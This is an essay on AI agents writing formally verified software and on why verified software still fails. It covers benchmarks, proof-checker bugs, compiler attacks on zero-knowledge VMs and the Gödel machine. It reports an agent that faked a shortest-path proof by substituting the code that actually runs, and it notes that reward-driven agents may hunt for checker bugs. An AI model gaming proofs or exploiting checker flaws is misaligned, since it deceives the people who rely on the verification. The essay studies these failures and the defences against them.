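CoCo-Prover, which looks for lemmas that several proofs could share, has since been tested on Vero with the code supplied. It finished 26 repositories with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 23 with GPT-5.6 Terra, while ordinary coding agents using the same models finished three and one, respectively. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Ye and colleagues because the set-ups differed. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so agents can probably do better now.

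### Easy to prove, slow to run

At very high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 finished slightly more of Vero's repositories when it had to write the code itself than when it was given the code, partly because it could choose code that was easy to prove correct. One repository finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. The supplied code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but takes 409 lines and is hard to reason about. With that code, every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications. When the agents could write their own, three of the four wrote code that tries every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest, and they proved all 19. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, that code would have to check 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take 77 years at a billion per second.

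Breen and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran AxDafny's verified programs on the original competition tests. Of the 127 programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. This is partly because the way Dafny translates programs into Python slows them down. But the specifications also didn't include any speed requirements, so the agents had no reason to write fast programs.

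One solution is to use the slow program as a specification for a faster one. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura suggests that people and AI write a simple version together, and that the AI then write an efficient version and prove the two equivalent. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents did this for 156 of the 189 Verina programs. They also produced 92 faster functions for 17 repositories that had been translated into Lean. The proofs show that the new functions match the translations, so any mistake in a translation would carry over to the faster function.

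### Checking the specifications

People had reviewed every specification in Vero, but some were still wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents challenge the benchmark by proving that the supplied code violates a specification, that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another.

This audit exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the repositories, about 1.4% of the total, and Ye and colleagues repaired them before scoring the agents. Eighteen came from mistakes in translating definitions into Lean, and 17 lacked a necessary condition. In one case, two specifications for a text decoder contradicted each other. One required the decoder to accept "=" as padding, while the other required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, which includes "=".

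The audit can only detect specifications that require too much. If a specification requires too little, the supplied code satisfies it, so there is nothing to disprove. Agents are also less likely to notice this kind of mistake, because it makes their proofs easier.

Even a strong specification doesn't help if the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. While Ye and colleagues were developing Vero, an agent had to write a function that finds the shortest path through a network. It defined the result as whatever length the specification required, which Lean allows in proofs even though a computer cannot run such a definition. This made it trivial to prove that the answer was optimal. A separate instruction told the compiler to run an ordinary path-finding algorithm instead, and the agent had proved nothing about that algorithm. The algorithm gave the right answers on 20,440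 test networks, so testing would not have revealed the substitution. Vero now rejects any submission that uses this instruction.

### Translating a textbook

For some tasks, a tool can generate the specifications. When an agent translates a program into another language, the specification is always that the new version is equivalent to the old one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applied this approach to the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof written in Rocq. For each statement, a tool generated a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. An AI agent then wrote a Lean version, another tool converted that back into Rocq, and the agent proved the result equivalent to the original.

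People still had to define "equivalent" carefully. Under the usual definition, any two true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore required the translation to match the original's structure piece by piece.

The agents translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Six very difficult ones were blocking the other 33. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job.

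The agents worked on one statement at a time and could rely on translations they had already verified. No model succeeded when it tried to translate a statement together with more than nine others that the statement depended on. The textbook's examples are also tidier than most commercial software, and the agents translated only its theorem statements, not their proofs.

### A verified compression library

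Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The result is called lean-zip. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main one, which de Moura gives in Lean, amounts to this:

```
if data has fewer than 1024³ bytes:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
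```

The theorem states that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. The size limit comes from how Claude wrote the proof, which used "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function may take so that Lean can verify that the function stops. Claude chose a size limit that made the fuel sufficient, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed that limit.

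This theorem would also be true of a library that returned all data unchanged instead of compressing it. The tests therefore still matter, because they check that lean-zip behaves like zlib.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had Claude attack the code. After 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. It believed whatever size the archive claimed for its contents, so a 156-byte file could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash.

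The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to obtain memory. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then had room for only 23 bytes but could try to read far more. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug until 4.29.1, which fixed it on 14 April according to the Lean (2026) release notes.

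## How can verified software still fail?

The two bugs in lean-zip were outside the code that Claude had verified. When verified software fails, the fault is usually in the trusted base. In 2026, people and AI models found several faults even in proof checkers.

### Specifications and interfaces

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems. Distributed systems run on several computers, which have to stay in agreement even when messages get lost or machines crash. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers, and Chapar stores data. The researchers read the code and documentation, then ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages, interrupted writes to disk and caused other faults. They also checked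 whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, occurred in the others.

They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the program to the network and disk) | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
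| Proved protocol logic | 0 | |

Verdi's shim layer used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in the text that clients sent. A client could ask for a key whose name included a line break and another command, and the servers would carry out both. After that, clients received answers to other requests. Verdi's proof covered how the servers handle commands and assumed that the shim layer passed on what clients had sent.

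IronFleet's code discards duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. If a client asks it to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and sends the request again, the counter goes up only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification, even though the counter could now go up by 2. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

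The zero in the table makes the verified code look slightly better than it was, because Fonseca and colleagues classify one of its crashes as a shim-layer bug. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server could run out of stack memory and crash in a function that Rocq had generated from verified code. The function's logic was correct, but the proof set no limit on its memory use.

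Even so, the result is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found 12 bugs in protocol logic, with at least one in each system. The sample contained 555 bugs in all, but they warn against comparing that total with the 16 they found in the verified systems, because the unverified systems are large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes.

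### Hardware that does more than the model

Hardware faults can undermine any proof about software, but Fonseca and colleagues did not look for them. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that a proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model covers everything the real system can do. Two well-known attacks, Spectre and Rowhammer, exploit behavior that most models leave out.

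Spectre, which became public in January 2018, works on code like this:

```
if i < n:
    x = a[i]
    y = table[64 * x]
```

Suppose a program checks that i is less than n, the length of array a, before reading a[i], and then uses the value it read to choose an entry in a table. If i is never negative, a verifier can prove that the program never reads outside a. But a modern processor predicts the result of the check from earlier runs and continues before the check finishes. After many runs with a small i, an attacker supplies a large one. The processor predicts that i is less than n, reads a secret byte from beyond the end of the array, and uses it to load a table entry. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the table entry stays in its cache, its fast temporary memory. The attacker can then work out the secret by timing which entry loads fastest.

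The Rowhammer attack can change memory without writing to it, because reading the same rows of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. In 2015 researchers at Google used this to take control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program, by flipping bits in the tables that record which memory a program may use. If an entry points to page 1,000 of the memory, a single flipped bit can make it point to page 1,016, which may belong to another program. Such an attack could break the isolation between programs on seL4 without contradicting its proofs, which assume that the hardware works as modeled.

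Engineers can add a known effect to their model, but a proof checker can't detect what the model omits. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), researchers planted errors in formal models of games and in proofs about them. A Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs but detected none of the errors in the games' rules.

### A valid proof about the wrong program

A compiler can also cause a proof to apply to a different program from the one people wrote. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies this problem in *zero-knowledge virtual machines*, which blockchains use to avoid repeating work. One computer runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran the program correctly. Other computers can check this proof much faster than they could rerun the program.

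Unlike the proofs described so far, such a proof covers only one run. It also concerns the compiled program, so if the compiler mistranslated the source code, the proof can be valid even though the result is not what the source code should produce.

Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, on which it relies, and tested them on two of these virtual machines, SP1 and Jolt:

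| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run small programs written to trigger each bug | 48 of the 88 bugs caused a wrong output on SP1 and 46 on Jolt |
| Compile 13 existing SP1 programs with and without each bug | No difference in output in 552 combinations of program and bug |
| Have an AI agent try to trigger the bugs on purpose in 20 SP1 projects | It succeeded in 12 of 366 combinations of project and bug |

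In the second test, the bug did not change the compiled program in 447 of the 552 combinations. In the third, the agent had to write a patch that looked like an ordinary improvement and didn't change what the source code does. It succeeded in 11 of the 20 projects, at about $40 per project. Four of the 12 patches led to a wrong output, and the other eight made the program fail on a valid input.

One of the four patches was for a program that edits a signed photograph and proves that it made only the stated edits. The patch added a faster way to make small changes in brightness. An 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, so negating −128 wraps around to −128. The patch used this to recognize −128 and leave it to the existing code. But the faulty compiler assumed that negation never wraps around, so the new code handled −128 as well and darkened the picture by 0. The virtual machine would then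 have proved that the unchanged picture was the darkened one.

Reviewing or verifying the source code would not expose such a patch, because the source code is correct, but a proof about the compiled program, like those for seL4 and OSS-Verify, could. Verifying the virtual machine would not expose it. The Ethereum Foundation also points out that the existing proofs about SP1 depend on assumptions, for instance that certain lookup tables are correct.

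Attackers are unlikely to run out of compiler bugs. Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, spent more than $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon, and they found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

One bug in a proof checker can be enough to make it accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Anyone who can get the checker to accept that 0 = 1 can then "prove" that an unsafe program is safe.

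Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in 2026. On 22 July they fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Six days later they fixed the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. In August they fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models.

One of Selsam's three bugs was an overflow, like the bug in Bentley's binary search. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, so it can reuse the space once nothing refers to the object. Each counter had 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built proof could make a counter wrap around, and Lean would then reuse memory that the checker still needed. An attacker could turn this into a proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers also stopped accepting older versions of GMP, a library that Lean uses for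 arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could lead to false results.

A false proof may also be accepted when the checker itself has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about a Lean command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base.

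People who write honest proofs are unlikely to run into these bugs. According to Lean's release notes, all three of Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input. But an AI agent that gets a reward for any accepted proof has a reason to look for such input. Openwall reported that de Moura said after the Collatz incident that "this is going to keep happening" and that AI systems are very good at exploiting these bugs.

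Lean's main defense is a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem on a computer that no untrusted code has touched. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code in it can't affect the rest of the computer, and exports it to a file. Lean's checker examines the exported proof outside the sandbox, and an independent checker called nanoda can examine it too. Lean's manual recommends this procedure only for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

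With both checkers switched on, a false proof has to get past both. The Collatz disproof did this by exploiting two unrelated bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that Lean's checker failed to examine one part of the proof, and the proof's creator filled that part with something that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

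One of Selsam's bugs was more worrying because nanoda, a separate program, accepted the same false proof. A third checker, lean4lean, probably does not have that bug, but it did have the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted the relevant code from Lean's checker.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. These cases show that two checkers can share a bug, although using several still makes a false proof much harder to construct. People increasingly have to rely on such checks. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

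### Is the trusted part small enough to inspect?

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue for the position of their company, Runtime Verification, that a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to find out whether the model matches the code and whether the specification matches what they want.

They give examples of AI systems getting both wrong. Researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of part of etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its servers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same series of tests, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real program.

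In another test, an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and the translated statement can be proved.

A specification can match the design and still leave out something important. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, although Runtime Verification says that KelpDAO's contract did exactly what it was designed to do. The contract had been audited but, as far as is known, not formally verified. Even a proof that it followed its design would not have stopped the theft.

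Writing the specifications for seL4 took half a person-year, a small fraction of the work on the proof. Tolmach and Klaus overstate this work when they say that seL4 took years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered. Specifying a program can take much less work than verifying it, even if mistakes in the specification are harder to detect.

Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, is more skeptical. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the code. Wilson sells an alternative to proof, so he has a commercial reason to doubt it. Without details of what the proofs covered, it is also hard to know whether the faults were in verified code.

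Raft's core has a formal model, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that a program is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, however sound the model. The bugs Antithesis found broke Raft's most important rule, that servers must never carry out different commands at the same point in the sequence. However, the model covers only Raft's design. Verdi's implementation of Raft has a proof that covers the code for the protocol itself, and Fonseca and colleagues found no such bug in that code. Antithesis' results therefore support verifying code as well as testing it.

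Fonseca and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their own study. Most of the bugs were in interface code and specifications, typically only a few hundred lines long, and tests aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16. They explain that the verified parts did so well because a bug can survive there only if a fault in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. The evidence from CompCert and lean-zip fits this explanation.

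There are two reasons for caution. First, the study excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it could not have found bugs there. Some of these parts are far too large or too secret for users to inspect. LLVM is also far too large to inspect, and in a little over two years its developers fixed at least 124 wrong translations that could plausibly affect Rust programs. Second, the argument about matching faults works best when different people write the program and the specification. If one AI agent writes both, a single misunderstanding can produce matching faults in both.

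The evidence still suggests that bugs in the trusted base rarely cause accidental failures. Existing programs almost never triggered the compiler bugs, and ordinary proofs are unlikely to trigger the bugs in Lean's checker. But attackers, or an AI agent that searches for any proof the checker will accept, can look for the weakest part of the trusted base and may find bugs that honest users would probably never encounter.

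## Why is most commercial software still not verified?

For decades, cost was enough to explain why so few companies used verification. Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. He also guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like the one for seL4. Verified parts of programs occasionally fail, but their record is good, so these failures don't explain why verification is rare.

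AI agents have made many proofs far cheaper. They have helped less with specifications, and the company paying for a proof still often gets only a small part of the benefit.

### What practitioners find difficult

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who had used verification and analyzed 29 of the interviews. The table lists some of the main difficulties they raised, next to what agents had changed by late 2026:

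| Difficulty | Raised by (of 29) | What agents have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 | They write many of the proofs, but people still have to judge the specification |
| Automatic provers are slow | 16 | They can sometimes rewrite a proof so that it runs faster |
| Working out the proof is hard | 12 | They can do much of this work |
| Proofs need upkeep | 12 | They can repair some broken proofs |
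| Requirements have to be clear | 11 | They can suggest rules but can't decide what people want |
| The cost may exceed the benefit | 10 | They have lowered the cost |

The questions were open-ended, so a low number doesn't mean the other interviewees disagreed. All of them had chosen to work on verification, and 17 of the 30 helped develop the tools they used. The study is therefore weak evidence about engineers who never tried verification.

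Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude as an agent to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could use the same piece of data in conflicting ways. According to Lean's developers, the work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines. Sergey estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI, or four to five times as long. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. He used models from late 2025 and early 2026, so the gain is probably larger now.

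Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that, in the company's blockchain software, every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of it.

### When nobody can define "correct"

Proving a program correct requires a definition of correct, and for much commercial software nobody can write one. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can describe exactly what an engine should do, but a good seat depends on comfort, taste and what buyers ask for, which no formula fully captures.

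A social media feed has the same problem:

```
feed(user):
    posts = recent posts by authors the user has not blocked
    return the 20 posts with the highest score(user, post)
```

We could prove that this function never shows a post by a blocked author and always picks the 20 posts with the highest scores. But the score is a machine-learning model's prediction of what the user wants to see. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of every score, users would get the 20 posts the model predicted they would like least, and both theorems would still be true.

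Keles therefore wants people to stop calling whole programs "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved. The phrase did less harm when a proof took years, because researchers had their reputations at stake and other experts reviewed the result, so readers could assume that the theorem was worth proving. Agents can now produce proofs of trivial properties in bulk.

Specifications can also be missing at levels of software that users never see. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that C has no specification language nearly as well established as C itself. Even within one compiler, GCC, one part treats a pointer as an address that also carries information about which object it came from, while another treats it as a plain number. These definitions allow different optimizations, so anyone who wants to prove something about C code has to decide which one to assume.

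### Can AI work out the rules?

Some rules are implicit in the code but not documented. For example, a database should return the same rows whether or not it uses an index. A database that breaks this rule may not crash, so a test that only looks for crashes won't detect the error.

A study that Anthropic published in December 2026 gives some idea of how well AI can infer such rules. Help Net Security reports that the researchers chose 21 known bugs, nine in the database SQLite and the rest in image and compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. To succeed, the model had to supply an input for which the old and fixed versions gave different results. It had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half of the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the code broke.

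| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

In a fourth method, the model directed a tool that explores a program's paths using formulas instead of particular inputs. This method found no bugs without the rules. With the rules, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

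The jump from 8 to 21 suggests that most of the difficulty was in knowing what the code was supposed to do, since the model could find every violation once it had the rule. The comparison probably exaggerates this, because SQLite must obey a great many rules and the researchers supplied the one that the code broke, which was also a hint about where to look. A full list of SQLite's rules would be much less of a hint.

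Memorization may also have helped. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that were public by 2024.

Newer models are better at inferring the rules. In code review, without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model remembered, they found zero, one and five respectively.

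These "proofs" were arguments in ordinary language, and no proof checker examined them. This doesn't matter when the model finds a bug, because the input that triggers it shows that the bug is real. But if the model finds no bug, its argument may contain a mistake, so it can't replace a machine-checked proof.

Better models also won't be able to tell from code alone whether the rules they infer are the ones the owner wanted. If a shop's program gives a 10% discount on orders over $100, a model can turn that into a precise rule, but it can't tell whether the owner wanted 15%.

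### Keeping proofs working

Companies change most commercial software constantly, and each change can break a proof. Twelve of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. Eight complained of unstable proofs, which can fail after a tiny change elsewhere. According to Inc. Russia, even Apple has to be conservative about updating its verified cryptographic library because the audits take so long.

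A proof can also stop working when the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a small SPARK library for copying data in memory, which Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer prove it. Ochem knew how to repair the proof but expected it to take several days, and kept putting it off.

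In 2026 Ochem asked an AI agent to make the repairs and gave it the code, the tools and an old blog post about the proof. After some discussion of strategy, the agent repaired everything in about an hour. It then simplified the proof enough to cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Atelier B's developers had avoided the same problem by freezing their prover, but this meant giving up later improvements to it.

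AdaCore sells these tools, and this was a favorable case. The specification hadn't changed, the code already contained notes for the prover explaining why it was correct, and the prover reported exactly which checks failed.

A change in what the program should do is harder to handle. Suppose a shop has proved that no order under $50 ships free, and then marketing offers members free shipping. When a programmer adds the offer, the proof fails. An agent could restore the proof by removing the offer from the code or adding an exception to the specification. It needs information about the marketing decision to choose correctly. If it always changes the specification to fit the code, the proof will no longer catch bugs.

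### Who pays and who benefits

Kleppmann notes that a program's users, rather than its developer, often bear the cost of its bugs. Suppose a bug would cost customers $10 million but cost the company only $1 million in refunds and lost sales. A $3 million proof that prevents the bug would be worth having, but the company would lose money by paying for it. If agents reduce the price to $300,000, the company has a reason to buy it. Cheaper proofs can therefore solve part of the incentive problem without any change in the law.

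Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think this won't be enough. Software companies profit from releasing products quickly, while most of the risk falls on users and society. Customers usually can't choose a less risky version, and many organizations that can choose one decline to pay for it. Train and aircraft makers, by contrast, have to satisfy a regulator. AI coding may make matters worse, since cheaper code leads to larger programs with more room for bugs.

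Every company that uses C would benefit from a precise, well-tested specification of it, but none would benefit enough to pay for one alone. The same applies to processors, operating systems and network protocols. Universities aren't well placed to do the work either, because research grants rarely pay for decades of maintenance and AI companies offer researchers many times an academic salary. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for major progress, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI.

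AI may reduce that work, since agents can write formal models of processors, as they did for the Signal proof. Someone still has to test these models against real processors and persuade different projects to use the same ones.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also suggest an easier way to start, which is to write the specification as an ordinary program that checks results. For a sorting routine, it would check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Developers can run this check with every test right away and, if the code is important enough, prove later that it will always pass. This needs no special language, and the tests may expose mistakes in the specification before anyone pays for a proof.

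### What the new companies sell

Investors are betting that demand for verification will come. The startup Harmonic has raised $295 million, according to Inc. Russia. Its AI system, Aristotle, was first built for mathematics. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the system scored 96.8% on Verina, the collection of short Lean programs on which other systems have since scored 100%. In October 2026 the company extended Aristotle to C programs and to chip designs written in Verilog (CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*).

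Most of the reported uses are trials. Chip makers are testing Aristotle, including Nvidia, which is also an investor in Harmonic. According to CNA, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle recreated some of the lab's reactor control software in four hours from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. In January 2026 Aristotle was still free for programmers, and Harmonic had no pricing plan, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026).

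Customers also need help deciding what to prove. In August, Index Ventures (2026), another Harmonic investor, advertised a job at the company for an engineer who would visit customers, find out which properties mattered to them and turn these into specifications. Harmonic is therefore selling expert labor along with its software, at least for now.

Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on OSS-Verify, tries to avoid this step by generating specifications from existing code, as it did for the translated textbook. It argues that this approach suits much of the work on large programs, because that work changes how a program does something without changing the result. The approach doesn't help with new features, and it preserves any bugs in the old version.

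&Truth, which Sergey and the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett helped found in early 2026, announced $70 million in funding that October. It plans to check programs in many languages and produce proofs in Lean that anyone can inspect. The company claims that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own tools add another factor of 100, which together would cut a year of work to about 12 minutes (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). It published no measurements to support this, and Sergey's own experiment with Move was only four or five times faster. Barrett and Sergey would still need specifications, as the New York Times reporter Metz points out.

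Two other startups illustrate how widely the market's ambitions vary:

- Axiom had about 20 employees when it raised $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Like Harmonic, it is moving from mathematics to checking code, much of it written by AI (The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*).
- Pramaana Labs raised $27 million in June to check AI systems' answers against the rules of fields such as tax, finance and medical diagnosis (SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026)). Tax law at least comes with written rules, although someone has to translate them into logic. Medical diagnosis has far fewer rules that always hold.

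Harmonic, Axiom, &Truth and Pramaana have together raised at least $590 million. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want funding on about this scale for shared foundations, but investors expect these companies to build products, and much of the money went into mathematics. &Truth plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software, which could provide some of those foundations.

Most people who benefit from verification today get it through a browser with verified cryptography or a cloud service that checks its customers' access rules, rather than by buying it from a startup.

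### Kleppmann's prediction, a year later

In the same December 2025 article, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He expected proof-writing to become fully automatic within a few years, after which the main difficulty would be writing the right specification. Eventually, he thought, culture would limit adoption, because programmers would take time to realize that verification had become practical.

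The part of the prediction about proofs came true within a year, when AI agents wrote the OSS-Verify and Signal proofs, though Tom's Hardware notes that the Signal work still needed people. The Anthropic study also supports the part about specifications.

Keles believes that verification has gone mainstream, citing the number of startups and the interest from people who lead development of popular coding tools. This shows that the idea has become fashionable, but not that ordinary programmers write specifications and maintain proofs as part of their jobs, which is a better test of whether a method is mainstream. Most of the large proofs of 2026 came from AI companies working on other people's code, or from specialists at companies like Microsoft and Apple.

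### Where verification pays

Verification is most likely to be worth its cost when the code is fairly stable, people can state the property they want, a failure would be expensive, and engineers can model whatever the program interacts with. The practitioners' answers are broadly consistent with this. Twenty-two of the 29 named the importance of the software as a main reason to verify it, and eight mentioned how many people use it.

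| | Stable code? | Statable property? | Costly failure? | Modelled environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic routine | Yes | Yes, it matches the standard | Yes | Mostly, except for some timing leaks |
| Code that charges customers | Usually | Yes, it never charges twice for one order | Yes | Only with assumptions about the payment company |
| Social media feed | No | Only in part | Sometimes | No, because it depends on what people like |

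Agents have relaxed the conditions about stability and cost, because a cheap proof is easier to redo and doesn't have to prevent a disaster to pay for itself. They have done less about the other two. Consider how a shop might charge for an order:

```
pay(order):
    if order.paid:  return
    charge(order.card, order.total)
    order.paid = true
```

If every call finishes before the next one starts, we can prove that the shop never charges twice for the same order. But if the computer loses power between the last two lines, the payment company has taken the money and the shop has no record of it. When the customer tries again, the shop charges the card a second time.

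A common solution is to send the order number with each charge, so that the payment company can ignore repeats. The proof then assumes that the payment company does this. The shop still has to watch customers use the payment form to find out whether they understand it.

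## Can a program prove that its own replacement is safe?

Suppose an AI system rewrites its own code a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive every rewrite is about 37%. In the 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (published in 2008), Yudkowsky suggested that chip design shows how to make the risk per rewrite far smaller.

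Engineers cannot patch a chip's 155 million transistors after it is sold, so they use proofs that people guide and machines check. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, but a person reading ten billion steps would almost certainly miss a mistake. In 2006 automatic provers could not find such proofs alone, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine a designer's inventiveness with a machine's reliability, and so keep its goals through very many rewrites of itself.

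Such a system would also have a reason to keep its goals. Being able to change its goals doesn't necessarily give a program a motive to do so, just as someone who doesn't want people to die would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder. Yudkowsky points out that engineers can choose designs they understand, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a replacement is safe.

AI agents now write proofs millions of lines long, so the part about proofs has held up well. The comparison with chips is weaker, because a chip can have a precise specification, such as "multiplies correctly", but nobody has one for an AI system's goals. A chip also does not approve the next chip. If an AI system's replacement will approve further replacements, a proof that the first replacement is safe has to cover decisions based on proofs that nobody has found yet.

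### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described a program that replaces itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It has four main parts:

- a *problem solver*, which deals with the outside world and can start out as any ordinary learning program;
- a *utility function*, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life;
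- *axioms* that describe the hardware, the environment, the cost of each computation, the utility function and the machine's own initial program;
- a *proof searcher*, which looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is a good idea.

The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. Before it does so, it must prove a statement of this form for some future time t:

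utility if it switches at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t.

The statement includes a time t because the machine's memory keeps changing during the search. Once the machine has a proof, it checks that t has not passed, waits until then and runs the new program.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. Switching now must therefore be better than waiting for a later rewrite, and Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense. That result assumes that the axioms are consistent.

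The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial program begins with an enormous calculation, while the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever. A short proof shows that abandoning the calculation to press the lever would bring more reward, but not that it would be safer. If the best strategy is to press the lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

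The proof searcher tries every program that might generate a suitable proof, and gives short programs more time than long ones. With 64 possible instructions, the search may take roughly 64ᴸ times as long as running the right program alone, where L is that program's length. For a program of 40 instructions, this factor is more than 10⁷². Schmidhuber hoped the machine would escape this delay by improving its own searcher, but it has to find the first improvement with the original, slow searcher.

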